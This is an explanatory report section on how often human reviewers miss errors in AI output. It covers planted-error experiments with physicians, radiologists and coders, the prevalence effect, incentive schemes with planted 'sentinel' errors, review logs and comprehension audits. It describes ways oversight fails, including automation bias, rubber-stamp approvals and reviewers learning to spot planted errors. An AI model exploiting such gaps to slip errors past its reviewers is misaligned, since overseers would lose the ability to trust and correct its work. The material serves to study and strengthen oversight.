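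Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what false threats look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners who look for signs of an artificial image could miss real threats. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Reviewers of AI reports could learn even faster to recognise the habits of whoever plants the errors, especially if one person writes them all. Several people should therefore take turns writing the errors and base new ones on recent failures.

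## How many errors people find in AI output

In the planted-error tests described so far, people reviewed journal papers or X-ray images. In a few other experiments, people judged AI output, or what they believed was AI output, that contained known errors. These experiments were all small and used material much shorter than a 12,000-word report.

### Wrong conclusions in short answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of an AI answer affects how well people judge it. Their 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics, and most regularly did analytical work or made decisions. Each participant judged 15 answers that ChatGPT had written to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular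 unstated assumption. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a yes or no. In seven of the 15, the researchers put an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged.

The answers were 42 to 150 words long, with a median of 70, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives their model's estimates and the d′ (sensitivity) calculated from them.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
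|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 21% | 0.3 |

Someone tossing a coin would reject half of the wrong answers. With the short answers, participants rejected correct answers about as often as wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They did best with medium-length answers, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that these give readers enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them, and recommend limiting the length of AI answers unless the user asks for more.

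That recommendation goes further than the evidence supports. Seven wrong answers across three lengths is an average of just over two per length. If the medium answers happened to contain the most obvious contradictions, the results would look the same. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it cannot reliably separate difficulty from length. It also doesn't allow for differences between participants, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

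The experiment also provides little evidence about long documents. Its longest answer takes about 38 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average reading speed. The invented report is 80 times as long, and its reviewer has to cope with lapses in attention and fatigue, and may not reach every page.

Participants often accepted a wrong conclusion that contradicted the analysis directly above it. Some noticed, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". Participants didn't need a source to catch these errors, and they had many chances to become suspicious because nearly half of the answers contained such an error.

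### Physicians editing replies to patients

Physicians are reviewing AI drafts in earnest. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages from patients. Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a simulation, published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were faulty:

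- one misspelled the name of a medicine
- one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four faulty drafts, but this is weak evidence of unusual skill, because if every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four is about 22%.

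Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft without fixing the error. An edit therefore doesn't show that the physician caught the error.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but no group received more or fewer faulty drafts, so the experiment can't confirm it. No group wrote replies from scratch either, so we also can't tell whether the physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without an AI draft.

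The task resembles real review more closely than the critical-thinking test does, because practising professionals edited the kind of text they handle at work. But with only 20 physicians, the estimates are quite uncertain. If seven of them catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 18% to 57%. The average also depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose. Two of them were failures to recognise an emergency, which a physician can only notice by thinking about the patient's message independently of the draft.

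### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured the first effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, 27 radiologists in the experiment rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

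| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. The scores in the first column include any help from correct suggestions, so radiologists working alone might have scored below 80%. They may also have made some of the incorrect ratings even without a wrong suggestion. A more recent simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, which is a better test of whether the suggestion misled the trainee.

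Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out at 62%. With 5% wrong, it would be 77% if they responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study.

Later experiments have found similar effects, though not in everyone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. It is uncertain whether very experienced readers are really unaffected,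 because each percentage comes from only 30 readings and wrong suggestions did sway the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is better evidence of harm than the mammogram experiment because it compares the same readers with and without AI, although ten readers is a small group. The equivalent danger for someone reviewing an AI-written report is a section that the AI has marked as needing no attention.

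Training and scepticism about machines may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, those given deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. Because all the physicians had the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People may find it hard to disregard a plausible answer once they have seen it.

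People can still do better work with AI overall. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44% less screen-reading work. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no higher with AI. When the AI is usually right, the benefit of its correct suggestions can outweigh the harm from its wrong ones. The experiments with deliberate errors measure only that harm, which is what matters for estimating how many of an AI's errors a reviewer will miss.

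### Why people miss rare errors

Errors were far more common in the experiments above than they will be for most reviewers. About 22% of the physicians' drafts were faulty, as were 30% of the suggestions to radiologists and 47% of the critical-thinking answers, compared with 5% of the claims in the invented report. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

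Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, first demonstrated the low prevalence effect experimentally. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which experts missed 30% of the cancers when researchers slipped the cases into their ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

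Whether people find a target seems to depend on how often that type of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong figures in AI reports may therefore still miss the first invented court case.

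Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People may need stronger evidence before they report a target. They also look directly at fewer of the rare targets and more often dismiss the ones they do look at. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose that people searching for rare targets get bored and stop paying attention. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on half of the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, they asked the person what they had been thinking about.

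People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this accounted for most of the prevalence effect in the majority of the analyses. On screens with a target, a model that used only mind wandering fitted people's accuracy at least as well as models that also used the target's rarity. This is a correlation, because mind wandering can't be assigned experimentally. If mind wandering does explain the effect, the estimate for the invented report should not deduct for lapses and then deduct the full amount for rare errors, because the attention term, *a*, in the catch-rate formula would already include part of the loss from rarity.

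The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one, which added short periods of common targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate".

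All of this evidence comes from tasks where people look at pictures and usually give one quick answer per image. Someone reviewing text reads for meaning and can go back and correct a hasty judgement. The effect probably carries over to text to some degree, because boredom and the expectation that everything is fine are not specific to images, but its size in text is unknown.

### The cost of keeping reviewers vigilant

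Attention also takes effort, and a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to make it. Bastani and Cachon, two researchers at the Wharton School, base an economic argument on this, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A company might then reasonably delay using a better AI, do without human review, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

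An invented example shows why it can be expensive to motivate a reviewer with bonuses for correct claims. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to check 300 claims, or two minutes per claim, and values the effort of each check at €1. Checking a claim raises the chance of catching an error in it from 20% to 80%. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checks, and pays only a bonus for each claim that is right at the end. If 5% of claims are wrong, checking a claim raises the chance that it ends up right by 3 percentage points (5% × 60 percentage points). The bonus must therefore be at least about €33 per claim to justify €1 of effort. About 297 claims will be right after the review, so the employer pays around €9,900 for €300 worth of effort. If the AI improves and only 1% of claims are wrong, the bonus must rise to about €167 per claim, and the total approaches €50,000.

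Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as a large bonus for a nearly perfect report, can't escape the problem entirely, but the lower bound on their expected payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p* if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. When *p* falls from 5% to 1%, 1/*p* becomes five times as large, while its logarithm grows by only about half. The paradox is therefore much less severe if the employer can use complicated contracts.

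It also depends on what the employer can observe and do. Yin and colleagues assume that pay for a task can never fall below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers for missed errors would not need to pay so much for correct claims, though few reviewers would accept such a contract. The employer could also pay for each genuine correction instead of each correct claim. In the example, a reward of €33 gives the reviewer the same reason to check, but the employer pays it only about 12 times, or €400 in all. With a 1% error rate, the reward would be €167 and the employer would pay it 2.4 times on average, again about €400. But somebody would have to verify the corrections, and a reviewer might not work hard for such a rare reward.

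Yin and colleagues propose paying for planted errors, which they call sentinels. If the employer plants errors in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus *b* for each one found, a reviewer indifferent to risk chooses the effort *e* at which

$$\rho \, b \, q'(e) = c'(e)$$

Here *q′* is how much the chance of catching an error rises with a little more effort, and *c′* is what that effort costs the reviewer. The AI's error rate does not appear in the equation, so a better AI doesn't make vigilance more expensive. Planting errors in 5% of the 300 claims and paying €33 for each one found would again cost about €400. As with the false threats at airports, the scheme fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors.

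People also work for reasons that a model of bonuses leaves out, such as professional pride or fear of harming a patient. According to Wharton's account, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. The mammogram experts studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues are a partial counterexample. They looked for a rare disease for more than two hours and the share of cancers they found didn't fall, but they weren't checking a machine that was almost always right.

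Wharton more practically suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If the reviewer knew that all 15 errors were among 30 particular claims, half of those claims would be wrong and a bonus of about €3.30 would be enough.

### When better AI leads to fewer missed errors

When errors are rarer, reviewers can miss a larger share of them and still let fewer through. In 1,000 searches at Wolfe's higher prevalence, people miss 35 of 500 targets (7%). At the lower prevalence, they miss three of ten (30%).

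The following invented cases show how the number of missed errors can fall or rise as the AI improves.

| Change | Errors | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes 80% fewer errors in one report | 15 → 3 | 31% → 10% | 10.4 → 2.7 |
| The AI makes 40% fewer errors, but a very good reviewer relaxes | 15 → 9 | 90% → 70% | 1.5 → 2.7 |
| The AI makes 80% fewer errors per report, but the reviewer gets ten reports instead of one | 15 → 30 | 31% → 10% | 10.4 → 27 |

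If the AI's errors fall by a larger percentage than the share the reviewer used to catch, the number of missed errors in the same amount of output must also fall. In the first case, the reviewer originally caught 31% of errors, so after an 80% drop in errors, fewer would remain even if the reviewer stopped checking. Most detection rates in the experiments above are low, so a moderately better AI would usually reduce missed errors even if reviewers became less vigilant, though the risk of an increase is greatest where reviewers now catch most errors.

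The third case illustrates Naito's point about fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit as much as they like. If volume grows faster than the error rate falls, more errors get through. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer nearly doubled in ten months, so defects per change would have had to fall by about half to keep the total from growing.

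How much a reviewer relaxes depends on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that whether a better AI improves the joint result depends on how workers who misjudge its ability adjust their effort. In Lijo's model, workers who know the true error rate reduce their checking only enough to keep missed defects roughly constant. Workers who overestimate the AI would presumably check even less and miss more defects.

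### Why the detection rates cannot be averaged

The table also includes the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues.

| Study | Reviewers and task | Faulty material | Share caught or judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals judging AI answers of 42–150 words | 7 of 15 answers | 25% short, 54% medium, 31% long |
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by PcMED Project | 20 physicians editing AI-drafted replies | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% |
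| Si and colleagues | 16 people judging claims with a ChatGPT explanation | Claims with a wrong explanation | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rating mammograms beside supposed AI ratings | 12 of 40 ratings | 20%, 25% and 46%, from least to most experienced |
| Eye-tracking experiment described by Sánchez | 10 readers of breast-screening images with AI prompts | Cancers the AI missed | 39%, compared with 71% without AI |

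Most of these figures lie between 20% and 40%. So does the result of a coding-agent study described in the next section, where people resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (errors that set off no warning and pass the visible automatic checks). This agreement is largely a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that people catch about a third of an AI's errors.

The percentages measure different things. Participants checking the critical-thinking answers could have been right about half the time by guessing, but physicians could not fix a wrong diagnosis that way. Radiologists had to choose the right category on a scale, so they could be wrong without missing a cancer. The rates also depend on which errors the researchers used. The physicians' score could have been quite different if the researchers had replaced two unrecognised emergencies with four misspelled medicines.

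Almost all participants also judged every item, so these experiments measure something close to a detection rate and don't capture errors that reviewers miss because they never reach them.

An organisation without its own planted-error results could start from the experiment most like its own work. For reading without sources, that is probably the physicians' 33%, somewhat higher than the 20% assumed for the invented report (25% when attentive, reduced for lapses). For comparing claims with sources, the nearest figure comes from Si's experiment, where people given Wikipedia passages instead of ChatGPT's explanation were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly. That is well below the 72% assumed for the invented review. Replacing 72% with 54% lowers the expected catch rate for 65 compared claims and 235 claims only read from 31% to 27%.

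## What review records, time, gaze and confidence show

Few organisations know what share of errors their reviewers catch. They are more likely to have records of who approved an output, how long the reviewer had it open, what they clicked on and how confident they felt. These records are easy to collect, but they help to estimate missed errors only if they differ between reviews that catch errors and reviews that don't.

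### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* can test such records because the researchers knew where every defect was and recorded nearly everything the participants did. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through hidden automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

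The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third, with a comment exposing the problem. In one silent defect, a function that totalled members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In the other, the code merged back-to-back classes in a timetable as if they overlapped.

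Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one case with no usable result. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the timetable to 9 in 12 for the refunds.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they have checked, measured here by ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what reviewers visibly do, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. An organisation can record the first two in everyday work, but it needs known defects, such as planted errors, to measure the third.

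### Confidence and perceived thoroughness

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the silent defect remained. Sending work to a second reviewer whenever confidence was 3 or lower would have led to a second review in only nine of those 43 cases.

Participants were slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't, averaging 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence hardly changed. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

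Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants rated themselves an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend significantly more time or run significantly more tests than people who gave themselves low ratings. A manager could reasonably ask for a second look when a reviewer's rating is unusually low for that person, but should not use the ratings to rank reviewers.

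Even the comparison within one person has a weakness, because participants gave the ratings after finishing, when those who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough.

### What activity logs count

Most of these reviews would have looked diligent in an activity log, because participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases. The researchers read participants' test code and their messages to the agent to determine how far each check went.

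| Stage reached | Cases | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

(Participants fixed the remaining two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.)

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants only reran the supplied example, asked the agent to "check" its work, or did something similarly general. Even a relevant test could miss the defect. In the refunds task, the code handled cancelled charges correctly, so a test with one would have passed. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

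Unlike Lijo's AI reviewer, people sometimes saw evidence that exposed the error without recognising what it meant. This happened in five of the 35 cases in the third row.

Counting checks would also have hidden the improvement between rounds. Participants did extra checking in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect through that checking rose from 31% to 54%. A useful log would therefore need to record what each check could have revealed. For the invented market report, "opened the annual filing" is weak evidence, while "compared the 2024 revenue figure with the income statement" at least shows which error the reviewer could have caught.

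### Skill and recent failures

Organisations also know who did the review. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, which is a reason not to treat experience with AI tools as a qualification for reviewing AI output.

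A recent failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, a reviewer's performance just after catching an obvious mistake is a poor guide to their performance after a run of good output.

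### Time on task

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The link between time and success remained strong after adjusting for the round, the task's position and each person doing several tasks. Time spent distinguished good reviews from bad ones more clearly than any other measure a company could collect automatically.

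Making people spend longer would not necessarily help them find more, because someone who finds a defect then has to work out what is wrong, change the code and run the checks again. If everyone inspected the code for 5.8 minutes and those who found the defect took five more minutes to fix it, the averages would be exactly the same as those observed, but requiring ten minutes per review would not help reviewers find more defects.

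According to the typing records, on tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Multiplying these by the average durations gives about 6.7 minutes without typing against 2.5. Most of the extra five minutes spent on tasks where they fixed the defect was therefore not spent typing a correction. Participants may have been reading and thinking before they found the defect, but waiting for the agent to write a correction would look the same in the records. Settling this would require comparing the time people took to recognise the defect with the total time spent by those who never did.

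Review time is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different tasks. The refunds task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable, and almost all of them missed the defect. A company that used review time to compare different kinds of output could easily misjudge which kind was reviewed best.

Very short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. Someone who approves the invented report after 30 minutes almost certainly skimmed or skipped some of it. If the approval comes after three hours, the reviewer may have checked the report carefully or may have left it open during a long phone call.

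Elapsed time in software records is an even looser measure, because it includes waiting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging (joining the main code), after adjustment for author, month and size. They attracted about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of review. Reviewers may have read these changes more closely, or the changes may have waited in a queue while reviewers did other work.

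### Gaze and heart rate

Smart glasses recorded where the coding participants looked. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). But the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they fixed it.

Such a reversal can happen when people have different habits. If those who fix more defects also tend to make fewer fixations, the pooled data will link success to fewer fixations, even if each person makes more of them when checking well. An alarm based on the pooled pattern could then go off at the wrong moments. In the fuller statistical model, the relationship within each person was too uncertain to rely on.

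The rate of fixations also doesn't show where people were looking. Knowing that a reviewer looked at the line that handles refunds would be more useful, but as in ordinary reading, a reviewer can look at a line without taking it in.

Heart measures were no better. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. A smartwatch gave usable data on heart activity and breathing, but none of its measures reliably differed between correct and defective code, or between defects that people fixed and those they missed. Signs of physiological arousal fell gradually during the session, probably as participants got used to the laboratory. Averages over a whole task may have hidden brief changes when someone noticed a problem. To check this, researchers would have to match the signals to individual moments and calibrate them for each person, which requires knowing when that person did and didn't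 catch an error.

### What "reviewed" means in software records

Most large software projects automatically record whether someone other than the author reviewed each change. As AI use grew at the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

However, people did not review fewer changes. The company was producing 3.1 times as many changes by April 2026 as in early 2025. The table converts the percentages into numbers, assuming the coverage figures start from the same period.

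| Human review | Early 2025, per 100 changes | April 2026, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human-written comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | About 145 |
| None | 11 | About 100 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, the number of changes with some human review more than doubled, and the number with none rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment. AI-labeled changes were as likely to get a human review as comparable unlabeled ones, so reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular.

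Multiplying the 68% coverage by the 39% of silent defects that people fixed in the coding experiment would not show that human review catches 27% of such defects, because the coverage and detection rates have different definitions. Everyone in the experiment worked on the code for several minutes, whereas a silent approval takes only one click.

Bodkin and colleagues examined public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI research. People reviewed about 80% of merged changes that had no detectable sign of AI use. For changes with such signs, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers averaged the repositories' review rates and gave more weight to those with more regular contributors. In February 2026, for example, people reviewed 62% of changes with signs of AI use and 80% of the others when every change counted equally. With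 the contributor weighting, the rates were 75% and 76%.

A hypothetical case with two projects shows how that can happen. The large team reviews 80% of its code and the small team reviews 50%, whether or not AI wrote it.

| | Contributors | AI-assisted changes | Other changes | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team | 20 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Small team | 2 | 300 | 100 | 50% |

If every change counts equally, people reviewed 57.5% of the AI-assisted changes and 74% of the others, because most of the AI-assisted changes came from the small team. Weighting by contributors gives 77% for both. The first calculation shows how many AI-assisted changes went unreviewed. The second is better for judging whether teams review AI-assisted code less than other code, although it too depends on which projects are in the data.

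In the real repositories, human comments per thousand lines had also fallen by June 2026, to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and 46% on others. Reviewers may have been paying less attention to each line. But regular contributors were submitting 2.8 times as much code, at the median, and the same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as many lines would also reduce the rate to about 36%. The line counts include generated files, which people rarely need to read closely.

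Coverage looks far worse in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 33,596 AI-written changes in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these changes, 61% received no review from a person or an AI tool. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

Much of this seems to reflect the projects rather than the AI. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written changes in repositories that had both, and found that people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a formatting failure, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer could write such an instruction with or without reading the change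 carefully.

| Study | What counts as human review | What can count without careful checking |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | At least one review by a person other than the author | An approval with no comment |
| Bodkin and colleagues | A formal review by another person within eight weeks of the change's creation | An approval with no comment |
| Duma and colleagues | A person's participation in the review | An instruction to an agent, or a comment such as "thanks" |

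Duma and colleagues' "human review" category leaves out instructions to agents and automated tools, but it still includes remarks such as "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They tried to separate these remarks from real evaluation, but their automatic rules couldn't do so reliably because the two overlapped too much in wording and purpose.

None of these three datasets records how many defects reviewers missed, but they are useful for finding work that nobody looked at. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, for example, people eventually reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from high-volume accounts, which each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, often through automation.

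### Clinicians' estimates of their own checking

Where there are no logs, an organisation can ask reviewers how much they check. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used it for referral letters or discharge summaries. On average, the 56 users said they verified 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to a patient's record.

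The question was about outputs, so the 70% is the share of outputs that clinicians checked, not the share of content. Someone who checks seven short letters and skips three long summaries has checked 70% of the outputs but perhaps less than half of the text. The average also gives each clinician equal weight. If one person checks 90% of five documents a week and another checks 50% of 50, the average is 70%, but together they have checked only 54% of the documents.

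"Line by line" is ambiguous too. It could mean comparing every statement with the patient's record or just reading the draft slowly. At the detection rates assumed for the invented market report (72% for comparing and 20% for reading), clinicians who answer 70% would catch about 56% of the errors if they compare 70% of equally long outputs with the record and read the rest. They would catch 14% if they read 70% and don't look at the rest. Neither figure allows for omissions.

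Clinicians may also have overstated their checking because they know they are supposed to check. But those who skip some outputs may be choosing sensibly. A doctor who checks every discharge summary and skims patient leaflets could be doing better than one who checks a random 70% of each kind. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that their survey can't distinguish such selective checking from complacency.

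Users who trusted the AI more said they verified less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had seen a clinically relevant error said they verified 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more also have more chances to see one. Both findings compare self-ratings from different people, and that kind of comparison failed for thoroughness in the coding experiment.

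A hospital would learn more by surveying clinicians about specific recent documents, for example which of the last five they compared with the patient record and which entries they opened. It could check the answers against its access logs.

### Comprehension audits

Participants in the coding experiment sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. One said they understood the expected output but "not all of the implementation", so they ran the test cases and accepted the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies use comprehension audits, in which a person explains the work to an independent auditor without help, to expose such gaps in understanding.

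The auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering work and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting at short notice, so nobody could cram, and ask questions for perhaps 90 minutes. The team could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process behind it. A failed audit would pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

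In a fictional example, a team has built a system that runs experiments and promotes the best-scoring model. The team leader explains the design well, then says that the system leaves out runs that stop early. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit. People had reviewed every code change and all the automatic tests had passed, but the auditor discovers the mismatch only by asking a follow-up question.

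A second fictional team passes despite a poor analysis. Its engineer discarded an odd test result and couldn't justify doing so, but could explain what happened and why the cause was still unknown. The auditors recommend more rigour but pass the team because they are grading understanding, not scientific judgement. A pass therefore can't be converted into a detection rate.

For detecting a widespread loss of understanding, random audits need not be numerous. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* audits include at least one failure is

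$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure they encounter.

It is unknown whether they would, because Bodkin and colleagues had no real-world experience with the audits when they proposed them. They suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. Two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, aiming to agree at least 90% of the time.

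Agreement between auditors would show that they apply the same standard, but not that the standard predicts missed errors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were ineffective. Having the same teams review code with planted errors would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether people who explain their work well also catch more errors.

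## Directing a reviewer's attention with summaries, rankings and AI critics

A reviewer who has time to compare 65 of 300 claims with their sources has to choose which 65. Summaries of an agent's log, rankings of claims by risk, and AI critics (models that look for faults in another model's output) can guide that choice. They can help the reviewer catch more errors, but they also make the checked claims different from the unchecked ones. What the reviewer finds in the checked claims may therefore not apply to the rest.

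### Summaries of a browser agent's work

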